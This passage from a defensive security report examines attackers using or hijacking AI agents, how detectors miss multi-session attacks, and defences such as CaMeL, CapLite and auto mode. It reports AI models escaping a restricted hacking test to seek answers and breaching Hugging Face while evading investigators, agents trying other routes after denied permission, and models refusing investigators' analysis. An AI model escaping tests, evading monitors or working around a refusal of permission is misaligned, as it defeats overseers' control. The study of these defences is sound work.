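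That is about as long as the Drift attacker went unnoticed, so malware on a company's own computers doesn't guarantee early discovery. The connections to OpenAI could still have been a clue if they came from a program with no reason to use AI. A defender would need to know which program made each connection, since the address alone looks harmless. OpenAI could also close the account that relayed the commands, an option that doesn't exist with a private control server.

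In July 2026, Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* described a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic, which one person ran through Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs covering about a month, in which the Russian-speaking operator told the agent what to do in ordinary sentences. The agent wrote the server software, managed the infected computers and fixed faults. The operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs.

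When security products began blocking the old connections, the operator asked the agent to move the botnet to a new server. The new server was running six minutes later, which gave the article its title, but when the operator came back from a break about an hour and a half later, none of the infected computers had reconnected. The agent eventually found that some traffic was still going to the old server. All the computers were back online 2 hours and 40 minutes after the move began, although the break accounts for much of that time.

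In this case, the attacker used the agent as an assistant, while the clinic's computers ran ordinary malware. The infected computers contacted the control server every few seconds, so a beacon detector could have found them. Trend Micro notes that the malware's code was not disguised. The company recommends looking for regular outbound contact and unusual behaviour by system tools, because an attacker with an AI agent can quickly replace file names and other details that signatures depend on.

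AI probably makes a bigger difference after a takedown. The operator kept the instructions for rebuilding the botnet in three short text files, and Trend Micro concludes that removing a server is still effective but has less lasting impact. It advises defenders to also block the network connections and watch for attempts to reconnect. The old and new servers both received traffic through the internet company Cloudflare, so blocking the botnet there might have disabled both. The agent refused to build a self-spreading program, and the operator moved on to other tasks.

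### Agents that run on other people's models

An attacker who uses a commercial AI model risks losing the account if the provider notices. The attacker can avoid this by using a model that someone else has left open on the internet. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, October 2026) describes an agent designed to look for such models and for exposed MCP servers. The agent would use them to plan attacks on other targets, while its own tools scanned for weaknesses, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners.

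Researchers at the security company Symantec caught the agent with a decoy AI service, which had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. In the summer of 2026, they captured the agent's full instructions, which described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. That number is a design limit, and the decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the capture doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Symantec found only known techniques, but it believes that combining them in one agent lets less skilled people run a broad campaign.

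Attackers have many models to hijack. Over repeated scans, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 different internet addresses or machines running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, across 130 countries, though they may not all have been online at once. The owners lack the central monitoring that large AI providers use to detect abuse. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

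*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that defenders watch the connection between an agent and its model. The study, which included interviews with 14 specialists, examined how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate outside human control. It describes traffic to AI providers as currently the most reliable structural detection point, because advanced models run mainly on a few cloud services. An agent has to contact its model each time it plans another step, even if it changes everything else about its behaviour.

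Detecting agents by their requests to a model is less reliable when the model is stolen or exposed, because the requests then go to a stranger's server. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders will see less as more agents run locally, and they haven't tested their methods on confirmed incidents. The traffic would also reveal only that an agent was active. In a company that uses AI agents every day, a hijacked agent would contact the same model as before.

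The owner of a hijacked model can see more, because every request uses processing time or costs money, and the prompts contain the attacker's plans in readable form. The victims of the resulting attacks can still look for scans, malware and unusual connections. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, which describes a network of decoy servers, concluded that AI hacking agents existed but were at a very early stage of adoption. That assessment of adoption now looks out of date, given the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026.

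### Attacks spread across sessions

Many security tools for agents check one message or one conversation at a time. An attacker can divide a task across sessions so that no part looks harmful. For example, an agent might list files in one session, read a settings file in another, summarise the contents in a third, and send a report to an outside address in a fourth. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether detectors can connect such steps.

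The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary cases and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks. In the first set, a detector can recognise every attack from a single session. For the second, Azarafrooz used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite suspicious sessions until a detector that checks one session at a time no longer flagged them, with a limit of six attempts. The rewritten sessions kept details such as file names and web addresses, which could still link one session to another.

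Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately, and the second read the complete log at once. The third kept a memory of up to 50 fragments that seemed most relevant and judged those together.

| Detector | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, rewritten set | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
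| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first detector was bound to do worse on the second set, because the attacks had been rewritten specifically to evade it. More surprisingly, the detector given the complete log still missed half of the rewritten attacks, even though it could fit all the evidence in its input. The harmless material in the log seems to have diluted the signs of an attack.

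This also limits a theoretical argument that Azarafrooz makes for checking prompts instead of logs. If $G$ is the attacker's goal, $P$ the prompts, $E$ the agent's actions and $L$ the resulting log, and each depends only on the one before, then

$$I(G;P) \geq I(G;E) \geq I(G;L)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing contains about another. The prompts therefore contain at least as much information about the goal as the log does. But a detector may fail to use that information, as the one with the complete log did. The argument also doesn't apply to a stolen token, because an attacker who calls Salesforce directly leaves no prompt to inspect.

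A detector that reads prompts is itself at risk of prompt injection. Azarafrooz warns that harmless-looking pieces from different sessions can combine into an injection when the detector reads the complete log, so a company would also have to protect its detector from the type of attack it is meant to find.

The memory-based detector did best on the rewritten attacks, but the test was small and used one family of models. There were no false alarms in 14 ordinary cases, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 19%, far above the 0.1% limit in *CoCoSpot*. Azarafrooz intended the benchmark to compare general designs and says its scores don't predict rates on real traffic. Still, the results suggest that a company should connect evidence across sessions, and that giving a model the whole log isn't enough.

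### No independent measurement of detectability

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, July 2026) reviewed 99 sources on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. It found the least evidence on autonomous command and control, where agents keep an operation going and move it between machines without continuous human direction. It found no independent measurement of how detectable this activity is. Nobody has established which method would detect most of it, or how many false alarms that method would cause.

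The main example is a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test of their hacking abilities and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face reported that the agent collected credentials, moved its command and control between public services and used many short-lived computing environments. Investigators would have seen only part of the operation in each environment.

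OpenAI reported that its automated internal monitoring detected unusual behaviour. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, which it said took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse some of the attack material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers.

These accounts show that defenders have detected such an operation at least once. They don't give a detection rate, because the 17,000 events measure how active the agent was, not how many similar operations went unnoticed. Siddik also points out that it is still unclear when a log can show that an AI agent, rather than a skilled person, carried out an attack.

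To compare agent detection with botnet detection fairly, researchers would need a dataset like the labelled connections in *CoCoSpot*, but containing the actions of normal and hijacked agents at many companies. They would also need to include stolen-token attacks, in which no agent takes part, and count false alarms as carefully as successful detections. Large AI and cloud providers are best placed to assemble this dataset, since a single customer's logs contain too few attacks and little information about what happened elsewhere.

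## Narrowing what an agent is permitted to do

Nobody knows how reliably defenders can detect a hijacked agent, so companies also need to limit the harm it could do. Most remedies proposed so far either reduce the agent's permissions or check its actions with ordinary code, so they still work even if an attack manipulates the model.

### A separate identity and a token tied to it

When an agent uses its owner's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them took a given action. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user. For each request, the system checks the agent's identity and what authority it currently has from the user. The delegation can include conditions, such as letting an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network.

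If each agent has its own identity, a company can cut off one agent without changing the employee's password or stopping other agents. But a separate identity doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do, because the company could give it every permission the employee has.

Ibrahim and Li consider OAuth scopes too rigid for agents because a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions nobody listed. They support their own design with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic permission models. Neither can measure how many attacks the design would stop in practice or how many tasks agents could still finish.

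The agent's token should also be useless to anyone else. Tying it to a cryptographic key does this, as does the cruder method of accepting it only from approved network addresses. The address restriction has better real-world evidence because it blocked the stolen Drift token at Okta.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. After the Drift thefts, *A Day in the Life of a Security Defender*, from security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, called for frequently replacing both access and refresh tokens. This helps against a thief who copies the tokens once, but much less against one who can return to the supplier's server for the new ones. Even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for the three-minute export at Cloudflare.

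### Authority that can only shrink

An agent rarely needs everything its user can do. If $U$ is the set of actions the user may take and $T$ is the set the task requires, the agent should receive only the actions in both:

$$A_1 = U \cap T$$

If it hands part of the work to a second agent with its own permissions $F$, that agent should be able to use only

$$A_2 = A_1 \cap F$$

An intersection never contains anything that is missing from either set, so authority can shrink at each hand-off but can't grow.

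In the invoice case from the first section, an orchestrator passed a stranger's payment request to a finance sub-agent. Suppose the permissions were:

- $U$ = {read mail, send mail, read ledger, make payments}
- $T$ = {read mail, read ledger}, because the user asked only for a summary
- $F$ = {read ledger, make payments, read payroll}

The orchestrator then has $A_1$ = {read mail, read ledger}, and the sub-agent has $A_2$ = {read ledger}. The payment fails because the task didn't require one, even though both the user and the sub-agent can normally make payments. The sub-agent also can't read payroll, because this user has no right to see it, so the rule prevents the confused deputy problem.

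The rule gives much less protection if the user asks the agent to pay the invoices. Payments then belong to $T$, and the sub-agent keeps the permission to make them. The rule wouldn't block payment of a false invoice with the attacker's account number, because the "make payments" permission doesn't limit who can be paid. The company could narrow it to "pay suppliers already in the ledger", but then the agent couldn't pay a new supplier's first invoice.

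A support integration may need permission to read any single case, but an attacker can use the same permission to copy every case. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

Somebody also has to determine $T$ for every request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Three aims recur across the proposals: to demand little effort from users, to define the rules formally, and to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None of the proposals fully achieves all three.

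### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, web pages or other tool results. It writes a short Python program specifying which tools to call. A second, quarantined model can read untrusted text but can't call any tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a call that would send private data to the wrong person.

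Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a colleague a summary. The program has steps only for finding the notes, summarising them and sending the summary. If the notes include a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but the program has no step for forwarding anything. Hostile text can also affect which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planning model wrote.

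Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though this may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark more than the model's robustness.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the selected older attacks, but 17.5% of newly generated ones succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 test cases and only one successful attack against CaMeL. The agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor, another defence, against which 7.5% of the attacks succeeded. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for an agent that can do little damage.

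CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An agent can't list its actions in advance if they depend on what arrives in that day's mail.

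CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that two undefended agents averaged 11 and 14 seconds per task, and that delays with CaMeL were ten to a hundred times as long, or minutes per task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with GPT-4o needed nearly three times as much input and output text under CaMeL.

The protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added the outside email to its plan.

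They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. They ran these tests without CaMeL's optional rules on where data may go, one of which might have stopped the email.

### Checking each action against the request

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) proposes a stricter check that needs no program. Before the agent reads anything, a planner lists every action that will change something, such as a payment or a message. The planner can leave blanks for details to look up later. Ordinary code then checks each action before it runs. Any value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address, must appear exactly in the user's request. If the user asks for a $50 payment to a particular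 account, hidden text can't raise the amount, change the account or add a second payment.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL and three other defences. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a policy of permitted actions. In IPIGuard, it plans a graph of tool calls, and in DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence and a checklist. The test used 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. The last column counts text tokens (the fragments of words that models process), not OAuth tokens.

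| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Text tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

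Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT let attacks through when the model wrote rules that were too loose. With CaMeL, mistakes usually kept the program from running, which happened in 68% of one model's attempts. The larger models tested didn't write better rules overall, but none of the 15 was a leading commercial model, and CaMeL does much better with those.

CapLite's design explains why no attacks succeeded against it, but it completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. The check seems to cause only part of this loss. When Xu and colleagues removed the check in a test on eight of the models, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Poor planning was the more common problem. In 43% of the failures, the small model's plan left out an action that the task required.

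A request such as "email my landlord" is also a problem, because the address appears only in the mailbox. CapLite then asks the user to confirm the address. Nobody answered these questions in the tests, so the tasks counted as failures.

CapLite doesn't restrict the contents of messages. If a user asks for a reply to a named person, hidden text in the original email could still get the agent to quote the entire email, as in OpenAI's example of a self-copying prompt. The reply would go to the right person but would also contain the attack.

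### Certificates that fail when the tools change

CaMeL and CapLite both trust the agent's tools, so neither would notice an update that turns one of them malicious. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that covers the tools as well as the agent. It contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the name, version, code and permissions of every tool. The system recalculates the hash whenever the agent asks for access, and allows the request only if

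$$H_{\text{now}} = H_{\text{certificate}}$$

If the agent gains a tool or an existing tool's code changes, the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses access until somebody approves a new certificate.

In a pipeline of five agents running on real Claude models, Zhou's complete system detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a replaced one, while an ordinary OAuth check detected none. The system added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. But Zhou chose attacks that broke rules the system was built to check, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended. Zhou didn't measure how many tasks agents could still complete when their tools changed often.

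For a closed-source tool, the certificate covers only the public name, version and interface, so the tool's operator could change what it does without changing the hash. Hidden instructions in a tool's results don't change the hash either, and Zhou's system can only trace them afterwards from its records. If an agent can run any command, the certificate records that ability but doesn't limit which commands the agent runs.

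For postmark-mcp, whose code was available, the hash would have changed with the malicious version 1.0.16. Whether that change would have protected anyone depends on how updates were approved. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would require about 520 new certificates a year, and suggests automatic renewal and rules that accept a range of versions. A rule that accepted every version beginning with 1 would presumably have accepted the malicious one. A person approving each update would already have seen a long series of harmless ones, and might have approved the malicious one without checking it closely.

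### People approve by habit

CapLite and Zhou's certificates both sometimes leave the decision to a person, as do most commercial agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and show each one a clearly dangerous command among the usual prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

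The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but reports of real damage suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved approval prompts that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

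People also avoid the prompts by approving categories of commands in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that these approvals silently widen what the agent may do. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule. Many of the rules allowed the agent to run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

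Users might review approval requests more carefully if agents asked less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many may simply dislike the plan. Fewer prompts also don't necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

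Anthropic has a model review each action in the user's place. This check, called auto mode, became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, but would have let the other 116 through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

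In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running auto mode. The check accounts for little of this result, because the average success rate was only 0.09% without it. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned these tests, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason. Auto mode is safer than relying on a tired person, but it can't offer the kind of guarantee that CapLite gives, because its reviewer is also a model.

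*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission. One practitioner had refused several requests and couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach stayed within the limit. A sandbox avoids this uncertainty by making the forbidden action impossible, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

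### What each remedy leaves open

The table compares the remedies against an attacker who steals a credential, steers the agent with text, or replaces the code of an integration.

| Remedy | Stolen credential | Steered agent | Replaced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Makes it easier to revoke one agent's access | Only shows which agent acted | Only shows which agent acted |
| Key-bound, short-lived token | Blocks use without the key | No effect | Little effect, since the code can reach the key |
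| Shrinking delegation | Limits the thief to the token's permissions | Blocks actions outside the task | Limits the code to the permissions it receives |
| CaMeL | No effect | Stops untrusted data from adding actions | No effect inside a tool |
| CapLite's check | No effect if the thief bypasses the agent | Blocks added actions and unstated recipients | No effect inside a tool |
| Tool-bound certificate | No effect if the service accepts the token alone | Traces the attack afterwards | Blocks changes that the hash covers |

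Checks inside an agent would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce. In the postmark-mcp attack, CaMeL and CapLite would have approved a correct email to the right recipient, and the altered server would then have added the extra copy.

CaMeL and CapLite also depend on sorting text correctly into trusted and untrusted. In both, the planning model chooses actions and can read tool descriptions, so it would have read the altered description in the WhatsApp demonstration. A planted AGENTS.md file could reach the planning model too if a developer treated instruction files as part of the user's request.

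They would do better against Tenet's false bug reports, since a plan made before reading the report wouldn't include the attacker's package. But a developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to read the report before deciding what to do. A genuine repair may also require a new package, which the strict design would block.

CapLite might also stop HalluSquatting. When a user asks for a project by name without giving its address, CapLite would ask for confirmation before downloading from an account the model made up, though the user might approve the download out of habit.

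### Remedies that need other organisations

A company can use CaMeL or CapLite for its own agents, but it can't make an outside service accept key-bound tokens or another company's agent respect a narrower permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations share, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. At each step, the company that deploys the agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

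Old software slows this down further, since early MCP servers may never adopt the protocol's newer rules on tokens. Ibrahim and Li designed their system to add rules for agents on top of a company's existing permissions, without rewriting them. A company could also put a gateway in front of an old server to refuse calls outside the agent's narrowed permissions. The server must then accept connections only through the gateway, or a thief with a stolen token can contact it directly.
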